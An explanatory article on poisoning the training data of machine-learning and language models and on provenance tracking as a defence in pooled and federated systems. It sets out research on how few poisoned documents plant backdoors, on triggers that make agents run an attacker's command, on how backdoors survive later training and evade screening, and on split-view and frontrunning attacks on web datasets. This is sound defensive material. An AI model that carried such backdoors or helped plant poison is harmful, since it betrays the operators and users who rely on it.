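# Provenance tracking as a defence against training data poisoning in federated data systems

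## Pooled data, poisoning and provenance: what the terms mean

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who has handled it since. It matters in machine learning because a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves.

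The problem gets harder when the data come from many organisations that do not control one another. A federated data system is any arrangement in which independent organisations make their data jointly usable. A contributor is an organisation, person or device that supplies the system with data or model updates. Even if a hospital in such a system secures its own computers perfectly, its model can still learn from another contributor's tampered files.

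### Three ways of sharing data

The simplest arrangement is a central pool, in which contributors send copies of their data to one operator, who stores them together. One example is Cosmos, run by Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals. Epic reports on the project's public page, *Cosmos*, that the pool covers 310 million patients, 2,358 hospitals and about 52,500 clinics.

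*The Cosmos Collaborative*, the first formal description of the project, explains how a record reaches Cosmos. A hospital opts in and sends its older records, often in stages. After that, the software submits new data whenever a doctor closes a visit, a laboratory files a result or somebody corrects a chart. It encrypts each record and sends it over a network that hospitals already used for exchanging charts. It does not send doctors' free-text notes. Epic also monitors incoming data, and a large change in how often an item appears leads to a manual review. These checks are good for finding wrongly coded tests and missing units, but detecting somebody who is deliberately trying to look normal is a different task.

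Developers already train models on this pool. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used the records of 118 million patients to train models that predict the next event in a patient's history. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) followed in *Curiosity-0826-4B* with a larger model, of about 4.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

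Other systems leave the data where they are and send questions to them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses one such system, DARWIN EU, to study how medicines work in practice. According to EMA's *Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network (DARWIN EU)*, about 40 data partners have taken part in about 110 studies since 2022. Each partner converts its records into a common format, then runs the analysis on its own machines and sends the results to a coordination centre, currently at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam.

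Data holders sometimes release records as well as answers. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, the protocol for a trial on prescribing to people with Alzheimer's disease, describes one case in Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety network. Two health insurers ran a program behind their own firewalls to find eligible patients. For the final analysis, they agreed to share de-identified individual records with a medical school under a data use agreement. Anyone who trained a model on records obtained this way would again be working from a small pool of copies, but under a contract.

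In federated learning, data owners keep their data and share only model updates. Dana-Farber, a cancer institute in Boston, describes one such platform, which it shares with three other American cancer centres through the Cancer AI Alliance. A model goes to each centre and trains on the records there, and the platform then combines summaries of what the model learned at each. The first eight projects draw on data from more than 1 million patients.

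The main difference between these arrangements, as far as poisoning is concerned, is what the operator can inspect. The operator of a pool can open any record, but a coordination centre that receives only results cannot. Nor can the operator of a federated learning platform, who receives updates that are essentially long lists of numbers. A contributor to such a platform can also tamper with the update directly, without changing its data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this model poisoning in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and finds it most prevalent in federated learning.

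The word "federated" has more than one meaning. *Centralized and Federated Models for the Analysis of Clinical Data* (Li, Romano and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for systems in which the data stay local, and calls a pool centralised. The broader meaning, which includes pools, suits the subject of poisoning better because a pool like Cosmos has the same basic weakness as systems that keep data local. In both, the operator depends on data that other organisations produced on computers it doesn't run.

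### What poisoning is for

Attackers have had three rather different aims.

One aim of poisoning is general damage. The attacker wants the model to be bad at everything, so that people stop using it. Early attacks on spam filters made the filter throw out so much legitimate mail that it was useless. Defenders have the best chance of noticing this kind of attack. NIST notes that it usually shows up in standard performance measures, because accuracy falls a long way. An attacker who only mislabels examples may also have to mislabel a large share of the training data.

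Another aim is to cause errors on chosen inputs, which researchers call targeted poisoning. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) opens with a story about this kind of attack. A company stops receiving a supplier's promotional emails, while other mail arrives as before, because a dishonest competitor has corrupted what the spam filter learned so that it treats the supplier's name as a sign of spam.

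The third aim is a backdoor, which is a behaviour learned from poison that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In a well-known 2017 demonstration, described by Cinà and colleagues, a model that otherwise read traffic signs correctly mistook stop signs with a yellow sticker for speed-limit signs. Triggers in text can be particular words, whole sentences or a style of writing, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor doesn't require the attacker to decide in advance which inputs will go wrong, because it can affect any input to which the attacker can add the trigger.

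### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Suppose 40 hospitals each supply 25,000 radiology reports to a central pool that, unlike Cosmos, accepts free text. The pool then holds 1,000,000 documents. An intruder at one of the hospitals, Hospital 17, gets 250 poisoned reports into its share. They make up 1% of what Hospital 17 supplies and 0.025% of the pool, or one document in 4,000. The example uses 250 because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about that many documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

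The operator now sets aside 10,000 documents at random for testing, then trains a model to pick out urgent reports. The model's accuracy is the share of test documents for which it gives the expected answer. On average, two or three of the test documents will be poisoned. Even if the model got all of them wrong, its accuracy would drop by about 0.03 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

The score probably wouldn't drop at all. If each poisoned report in the test carries the answer that the attacker wants, a backdoored model that gives this answer is marked correct. The operator could avoid this by testing on documents from another source that are certainly clean. But those documents wouldn't contain the trigger, so the test wouldn't activate the backdoor and the model would still look fine.

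Attackers also have reason to preserve a model's ordinary performance, because a backdoor that damaged it would reveal the attack. The attacker assumed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* wants a backdoor that works when the trigger is present and leaves the model's abilities unchanged when it isn't.

NIST describes more specialised tests. Some try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, and others inspect the model's inner workings for signs of tampering. NIST also describes methods for cleaning the data before training by looking for examples that stand out from the rest. Some of the reconstruction methods assume that the trigger always sits in the same place. Cleaning works better when the poison is a fairly large part of the data than when the attack is stealthy, so it is less suited to an attack that poisons only 0.025% of the data.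 These methods can still be useful, but their limits explain the appeal of evidence that doesn't depend on the poison looking odd.

### One report and its paperwork

Take a single file from Hospital 17, a two-line report on a chest X-ray that ends with the words "no fracture".

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 letters and digits whatever the file's size. Deleting the word "no" from the file changes the fingerprint completely, and the method is designed to make it practically impossible to create a second file with the same fingerprint. If the hospital sends the hash along with the report, the operator can recalculate it on arrival and check that the two match. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies at home and abroad, recommends attaching a hash to every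 item in datasets that people download from the web and discarding any item that fails the check.

(Hashes have other uses too. Cosmos applies SHA-256 to each patient's identifier before a record leaves the hospital, so that Epic can match up one patient's records from several hospitals without learning who the patient is. That protects privacy and has no bearing on whether anyone has tampered with the record.)

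Anyone can calculate a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the report and the hash next to it will leave a perfect match behind. A digital signature makes this swap detectable. Hospital 17 keeps a secret number, its private key, and gives out a matching public key. The hospital's software calculates the signature, a code, from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits this exact file, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. The signature also helps when someone has to answer for a bad file. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can show it to a third party as evidence, and the signer can't easily deny having made it.

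A public key is only a number, so the operator needs a way to tell whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted body, that a given public key belongs to a given party. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates to the public. In a pool of 40 hospitals, the operator could instead check each hospital's identity once and issue the 40 certificates itself.

It is very important that the issuer checks identities carefully, because one attacker can pose as many contributors, which is called a Sybil attack. If the attacker in the example could register ten fictitious hospitals, each would need to supply only 25 poisoned reports to reach the same total of 250. Poisoned reports would then make up 0.1% of each hospital's share of 25,000 instead of 1%, so anyone checking a single contributor would have a tenth as many to find. All ten hospitals could hold valid certificates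 and sign their reports properly. Federated learning faces the same threat. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) cites work in which attackers degraded a shared model by adding fake participants, without controlling any real ones.

The signature on the X-ray report covers only the report's text. To record more, the hospital can attach a manifest, a signed list of statements about a file that includes the file's hash. The manifest for this report might give the department that wrote it, the date, and the program that removed the patient's name. If someone swaps the report, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. If someone edits the manifest, its signature will no longer be valid. But the manifest doesn't guarantee that its statements are true, because the signature will still be valid if the hospital's software enters the wrong date.

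The operator may then change the report for legitimate reasons, such as converting it to a common format or correcting the spelling of drug names. This produces a new file with a new hash, so Hospital 17's signature no longer matches. Lineage is the part of provenance that records which data came from which, and by what processing step. The operator adds a lineage entry, signed with its own key, recording the old file, the new file, the program used and the date. The NSA similarly advises storing each lasting change as a new entry, with the change documented, and not overwriting the original.

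With those entries in place, someone can trace a strange document in the training set back to Hospital 17, or find every file that descends from Hospital 17's reports. Tracing is more complicated in real pools. Waxler and colleagues describe how Cosmos removes duplicates and combines a patient's records from different health systems into one long record. A single training example can therefore have source records in several hospitals, and a lineage record that allowed only one source would be wrong.

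### Unchanged, from whom, and harmless?

Someone who checks the provenance of the X-ray report may want to know whether the file is unchanged, who supplied it, and whether its content is harmless. They can easily feel reassured about all three after getting a good answer to only one.

A cryptographic signature can show that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. If anyone alters the report on its way to the pool or in storage afterwards, the check will fail and the operator will know. This covers one route for poisoning, in which an intruder alters files after they have left the hospital. But if the intruder edits the report inside Hospital 17 an hour before the software signs it, the edited version will still pass the check.

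A valid signature shows which key was used to sign a file, and a certificate links that key to a name. Neither shows who was using the key at the time. A thief with a copy of Hospital 17's private key can produce signatures as valid as the hospital's own, and so can a malicious employee with legitimate access. The evidence these signatures leave points to the hospital, which may deter the employee but is much less likely to deter the thief.

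Cryptography can't determine whether content is harmless. The calculation behind a signature runs the same way on any string of bytes, regardless of what they mean. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists only two assurances that a signature gives: that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NSA says that content credentials, which are signed manifests for media files, don't on their own allow anyone to determine whether the content is "true". NIST also discusses protecting datasets with provenance and integrity measures as a response to general damage, and it places these measures after cleaning. This order is sensible because measures applied before cleaning would protect the poisoned data too.

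In the invented pool, if the intruder adds the 250 poisoned reports before Hospital 17 signs its share, all 1,000,000 documents pass every check. The provenance records become useful once somebody has another reason to be suspicious, such as a model that behaves strangely in use. Cinà and colleagues recommend audit trails so that, after an attack, the defender can work out which users were responsible and shut them out. If the operator can trace even one poisoned report to Hospital 17, it can start by searching that hospital's 25,000 documents instead of all 1,000,000.

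## Estimate how much poison an attack needs

The intruder at Hospital 17 got 250 poisoned reports into a pool of 1,000,000. Anyone who protects a real pool needs to know whether that is a realistic amount. Some researchers answer by counting poisoned documents, and others give the poison as a share of all the training data. Either figure works for a pool of fixed size, but the choice matters a lot if the pool grows. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the data must add more poisoned documents as honest contributors join, while one who needs 250 documents can succeed with the same number however large the pool gets.

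### 250 documents at every size

Earlier work on language models measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of a model's pretraining data can plant several kinds of backdoor. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally use more text for larger models. Their result therefore left open whether the attacker needed 0.1% of the data or only the number of documents that made up 0.1% in their experiments.

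*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* separated the two. Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each version three times, for 72 models in all.

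The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training in models of every size. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents.

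The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest run, or about one token in 620,000. If the attack had needed 0.1% of that dataset, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well in both cases, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller in the largest run.

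To check whether the result was specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues then tested a trigger that made a different model switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The team resumed training from the halfway point, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share of the data.

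They also used poisoned data to continue training copies of Pythia saved early, halfway and almost at the end of its original training. All three learned the backdoor after about the same amount of poison, even though one had already seen four times as much clean data as the earliest copy.

### Fine-tuning takes tens of examples

An organisation with a specialised pool may fine-tune an existing model instead of pretraining its own. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Souly and colleagues also tested attacks on fine-tuning and found that they needed fewer poisoned examples than attacks on pretraining.

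In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In another, they planted the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour, passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

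Fifty to 90 poisoned examples make up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Someone who tested only the smallest dataset might conclude that poisoning a 100,000-example dataset takes at least 5,000 examples, when fewer than 100 were enough.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the outer exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each further poisoned example makes that exponent a tenth smaller, which moves the success rate towards 100%. The number of poisoned examples needed rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth, which explains the term "near-constant" in the title. For pretraining,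 the best-fitting formula didn't include the size of the dataset.

The formula is a better guide to the trend than to exact counts. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and that slightly different data could have produced a different one.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. With 1,000 examples in the dataset, raising the learning rate 16-fold, from the lowest tested to the highest, cut the number needed from 90 to 20. In these experiments, the learning rate, which the operator chooses for other reasons, mattered far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data.

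There is some evidence that larger models need less poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The experiments used up to 50 poisoned examples, and the backdoor took hold with clearly fewer of them in the larger model. That model also kept its accuracy on clean inputs, at 96.6% to 98.3%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the paper compared only two models and tested the highest poison counts only once each.

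### Does the backdoor survive later training?

The 250-document result has important limits. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and an attacker may want something more complicated. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Above all, developers put a language model through post-training between pretraining and release. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and it could remove the backdoor.

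Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakens backdoors. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data alone, the German-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, backdoors learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 further clean examples.

They also simulated safety training on a small scale by training the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. This brought the backdoor's success rate in Pythia close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the defender because the corrective examples targeted the behaviour that the team had planted. An operator who doesn't know that a backdoor exists would need luck to choose such well-matched examples.

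A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported a more realistic test. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training to produce agents that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor made the agents run a command of the attacker's choice, which is much more serious than producing gibberish. The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text.

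The backdoor survived, and with poison at 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was text that could occur naturally in its work. The middle agent did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest agent reached only 10.5%. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent obeyed at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

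Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor, as is usual with this kind of attack. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Even a tester who knew the trigger could have been misled at that stage, because the attack's success rate was low straight after pretraining and rose only once the model learned the format in which the agent receives its tasks.

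A share of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is roughly 240 times the 250 documents their attack needed. But Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts, down to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents, and the largest model's success rate was still above zero.

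A complicated, reliable backdoor that survives post-training may therefore need far more than 250 documents, at least in fairly small models. Every dataset in this study was the same size, so the results don't show whether such a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the dataset. Larger models may be more vulnerable, since attack success rose with model size in every configuration the team tried.

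### Ten examples in a thousand

Several fine-tuning studies report the amount of poison as a percentage, which can make the attacks sound harder than they are. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, or about 1%. Their targeted attack uses no trigger. It makes the model include a name, place, year or animal of the attacker's choice in its answers whenever it performs one type of task, such as writing a poem.

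The experiments covered 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, and tested 16 versions of the attack on each. On the poem-writing task, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version made it appear in more than 70% of answers, and the highest figure was 91.5%. The content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average.

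The averages for two kinds of story-writing were lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%. Long answers were also harder to influence than short ones. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability, in contrast to the comparison of two Qwen adapters.

The type of fine-tuning made the biggest difference. The figures above are for LoRA. In a direct comparison, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of a few poisoned examples, while full fine-tuning spreads it thinly. Operators could therefore choose full fine-tuning as a defence, but it costs more and wouldn't necessarily work against other attacks. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a few dozen examples under several different training set-ups.

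In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) used the same proportions to attack a model that learns to reason step by step. They poisoned ten of its 1,000 training examples by altering only the reasoning, so each still had a genuine question and a correct final answer. After training on chemistry problems, the 14-billion-parameter model recommended a fictional textbook in 79.0% of answers about where to learn chemistry. Poisoned chemistry problems also affected answers on an unrelated subject, leading the model to recommend a particular privacy product in 69.0% of answers about online privacy.

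Planting a false belief was harder than planting an advertisement. The attack succeeded in 43.0% of answers when the belief was about chemistry and in 22.0% when it was about online privacy. When Chaudhari and colleagues varied the amount of poison, the success rate rose to more than 80% at 2% poison. In a separate experiment on computer code, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with 200 poisoned examples out of 20,000.

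Training on the poisoned dataset also raised the model's score on a standard mathematics test from 78.0% to 88.2%. The baseline is the model before any of this training, so the gain shows the value of the 990 good examples and isn't evidence that the poison helped. Still, a buyer who judges a dataset by whether it improves the model would have rated this one highly.

Further training weakened this attack less than the earlier results might suggest. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a second round of fine-tuning on clean data lowered the success rate from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model to prefer correct mathematical reasoning lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but made the model worse at mathematics. Screening the data didn't help much either. Chaudhari and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each example for consistent reasoning. At a setting that wrongly rejected 14%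 of clean examples, it caught only 18% of the better-disguised poison.

The 1% figure in these studies describes the experiments and shouldn't be read as a threshold. *PoisonForge* always used 1,000 clean examples, so ten poisoned examples and 1% were the same thing. The results don't show that an attacker would need 1,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000. It is safer for a defender to assume that ten or twenty might still do some harm.

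### General damage depends on the share

The amount of poison needed is different for an attacker who only wants to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with various shares of poison. They compared each with a clean model that had the same design, amount of training and settings. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by either random characters or French, but they measured how well the models predicted clean text rather than whether the backdoor worked. Because they were interested in overall decline, they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

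They found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the share of poison, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison. Halving the share of poison halves the damage if a is 1, reduces it to a quarter if a is 2, and reduces it to about 71% if a is 0.5.

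One might expect the exponent to be 2. A well-trained model sits at a minimum of its error on clean data, like the bottom of a valley. A little poison shifts the model by a distance proportional to the share of poison. Because the error surface is nearly flat at the minimum, the error rises with the square of that distance, and so with the square of the share of poison. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the model starts at such a minimum and the poison changes the error surface smoothly.

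However, the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and they varied with the size of the model and over the course of training. Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on rare examples. They built a simplified mathematical model in which they could calculate the damage exactly. If only a handful of clean examples bear on each thing the model must learn, a single poisoned example can outweigh them, and the exponent is low. If clean examples are plentiful everywhere, they dilute the poison, and the exponent is usually higher. In one version of the calculation, it is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

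Halder and colleagues say that extending this simplified model to real language models is a hypothesis. If it's right, a hospital pool would be better protected on common conditions, which have thousands of reports, than on a disease that appears in a dozen. Because the exponents drift, an operator also can't measure the damage from a given share of poison once and assume it will be the same for the next model.

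### The thresholds side by side

| Study | Training stage | Aim | Poison count | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Several backdoors | Set as a share | 0.1% | Backdoors took hold |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Backdoor: gibberish | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 0.00016% in the largest run | Worked at every size; 100 documents failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Backdoor: switch to German | 50–90 examples | 5–9% of 1,000; 0.05–0.09% of 100,000 | Success rate above 80% |
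| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training | Backdoor: run the attacker's command | About 100 million tokens | 0.1% | 92.7% or 10.5% in the largest model, depending on the trigger (at least once in 32 tries) |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training | Backdoor: run the attacker's command | About 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | Above zero in the largest model |
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Targeted: insert chosen content | 10 examples | 1% | 38.8% on average for poems; above 70% at best in 11 of 12 models |
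| Chaudhari and colleagues | Fine-tuning on reasoning | Targeted: recommend a product | 10 examples | 1% | 69.0–79.0%; above 80% with 2% poison |
| Halder and colleagues | Pretraining | General quality | Set as a share | Varied | Damage grows as a power of the share |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different tests. A model that obeys once in 32 tries counts as a success in one row but would usually count as a failure in another.

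### What happens when the pool grows

The number of poisoned documents matters for backdoors probably mainly because honest documents almost never contain a well-chosen trigger. Training on more honest documents therefore does little to undo what the model learned about the trigger from poisoned ones, and the attack only needs the model to see the poison often enough. Souly and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps that include poison. They noticed that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same step. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the effect of their extra clean data.

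General damage works differently because the clean data counteract it. A poisoned document that teaches bad spelling or false facts about pneumonia competes with all the documents that get these things right, so the result depends on the share of documents that are poisoned.

Targeted poisoning without a trigger probably falls in between. In *PoisonForge*, the clean examples included none of the tasks the attacker targeted, so nothing in the dataset contradicted the poison. If honest contributors had supplied several hundred good poems, the attack might have been much weaker. An operator can't count on this, though, because the attacker will presumably look for a task the pool covers badly.

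Suppose the invented pool grows from 40 hospitals to 400, each still supplying 25,000 reports, so that it holds 10,000,000. Suppose also that an attacker needs to poison 1% of the data to cause general damage. In the old pool that meant 10,000 reports, less than half of what one hospital supplies. In the new pool it means 100,000, as many as four hospitals supply. Growth helps defend against this attack because the attacker has to compromise more hospitals, and bad data on that scale is hard to hide.

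The attacker still needs about 250 reports for the backdoor. They can all come from Hospital 17, where they make up 1% of its share as before, but they are now only 0.0025% of the pool. The attacker can also pick the hospital with the worst security from ten times as many. Someone who reads 10,000 random reports has a 92% chance of coming across at least one poisoned report in the old pool but only a 22% chance in the new one, and would still have to recognise it.

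If an operator's rule tolerates bad data up to a fixed percentage of the pool, it becomes more lenient towards backdoors every time a hospital joins. A limit on how much data each contributor may supply works well against general damage, but to stop a backdoor by itself, it would have to be lower than the number of documents the attack needs, which is too low to be practical for most hospitals. In federated learning, the operator instead has to estimate how many contributors the attacker controls.

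For planning, it seems sensible to assume that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, and fewer than 100 during fine-tuning. A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents may therefore be inadequate, because an attacker who can insert 2,500 would still have 250 left.

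## Find where poison can enter the supply chain

If a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, an operator has to consider everyone who could add that many. In the invented pool, that includes the 40 hospitals and anyone who breaks into them, but other people handle the data too. Suppose the operator pays a company to mark each report as urgent or not urgent, then has its own engineers remove duplicates and convert the files to a common format. To save money, the operator fine-tunes an open model from a public website. That model's developers trained it on text from the web, so someone who edited a web page two years ago may also have contributed to the hospital model.

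Any of these people could add poison. Whether doing so would change the provenance record depends mostly on whether they act before or after the record begins.

### Web addresses that change hands

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could get poison into a large dataset. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little money, little skill and no inside help, and found two methods that would work.

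Both methods exploit the way people publish large datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each, and users have to download the images from the original websites. Publishers share lists instead of images because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive and handing out copies can cause privacy and copyright problems.

Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between listing and downloading. An address may serve a harmless image when the publisher lists it, but a user who downloads the dataset a year later gets whatever the address serves that day. An attacker can take control of an address by buying its expired domain name, then replace the images without changing the list or the captions.

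Carlini and colleagues calculated that less than $60 a year would buy an attacker enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. Older lists are generally easier to attack because more of their domains have expired. But when COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because domains had expired while the publisher spent nearly a year compiling the list.

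The team also checked that people still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and always replied that the image didn't exist. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To measure the possible harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. Attacks meant to make the model misidentify a particular picture succeeded 60% of the time, and those meant to make a safety filter flag a particular picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker needed images with suitable captions, however, so the 1,000 images weren't chosen at random, and the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains instead of $60.

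### Edits timed for a snapshot

Attackers can poison training data from Wikipedia even though volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live pages and instead publishes a complete snapshot twice a month, which developers usually train on. The snapshot preserves each article as it stood when the copying program reached it. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker makes a malicious edit just before that moment, so the snapshot contains the edit even if a volunteer undoes it soon afterwards.

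Carlini and colleagues found that copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so they could usually estimate to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. Of the edits that volunteers eventually undid, about a third stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, the team estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

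The 6.5% is a share of articles, not of text. The team also assumed that nobody would stop the attacker, although Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. They estimated the figure from public records and made no edits themselves. Still, English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so an attacker who achieved a thousandth of the estimate would have poisoned about 400, more than the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

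Private pools can have the same two weaknesses. If a pool stores links to scans on each hospital's server, the scan a reviewer approved may not be the one the model later trains on. A system like DARWIN EU, in which data partners run each analysis on their own machines, relies on nobody having altered the records since the last quality check. A pool that freezes a copy for training at midnight on the first of each month is open to frontrunning. An intruder could add poisoned reports an hour earlier, and the hospital's corrections the next morning would come too late for that month's model.

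### The hash check and its false alarms

The proposed defence against split-view poisoning is the hash check that the NSA also recommends. The publisher lists a hash of each image next to its address, and the user's software discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the publisher is honest and calculated the hash before the attacker took over the address.

Unfortunately, the hash check also stops a lot of harmless images. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but 1.8 million of those (62%) no longer had the same hash. Applying the check strictly would leave 1.1 million images, a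 third of the original dataset.

A failed check is therefore very weak evidence of an attack. The team looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they compared images by visual similarity and found one such domain among those with more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, but the team found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains.

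A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would let the user keep more images. The team advises against relying on one because an attacker can make a poisoned image with the expected hash.

False alarms should be less of a problem in the hypothetical pool, because its operator can store copies of the reports instead of links, and lineage entries would account for legitimate conversions. A mismatch without such an entry would then be unusual enough to investigate.

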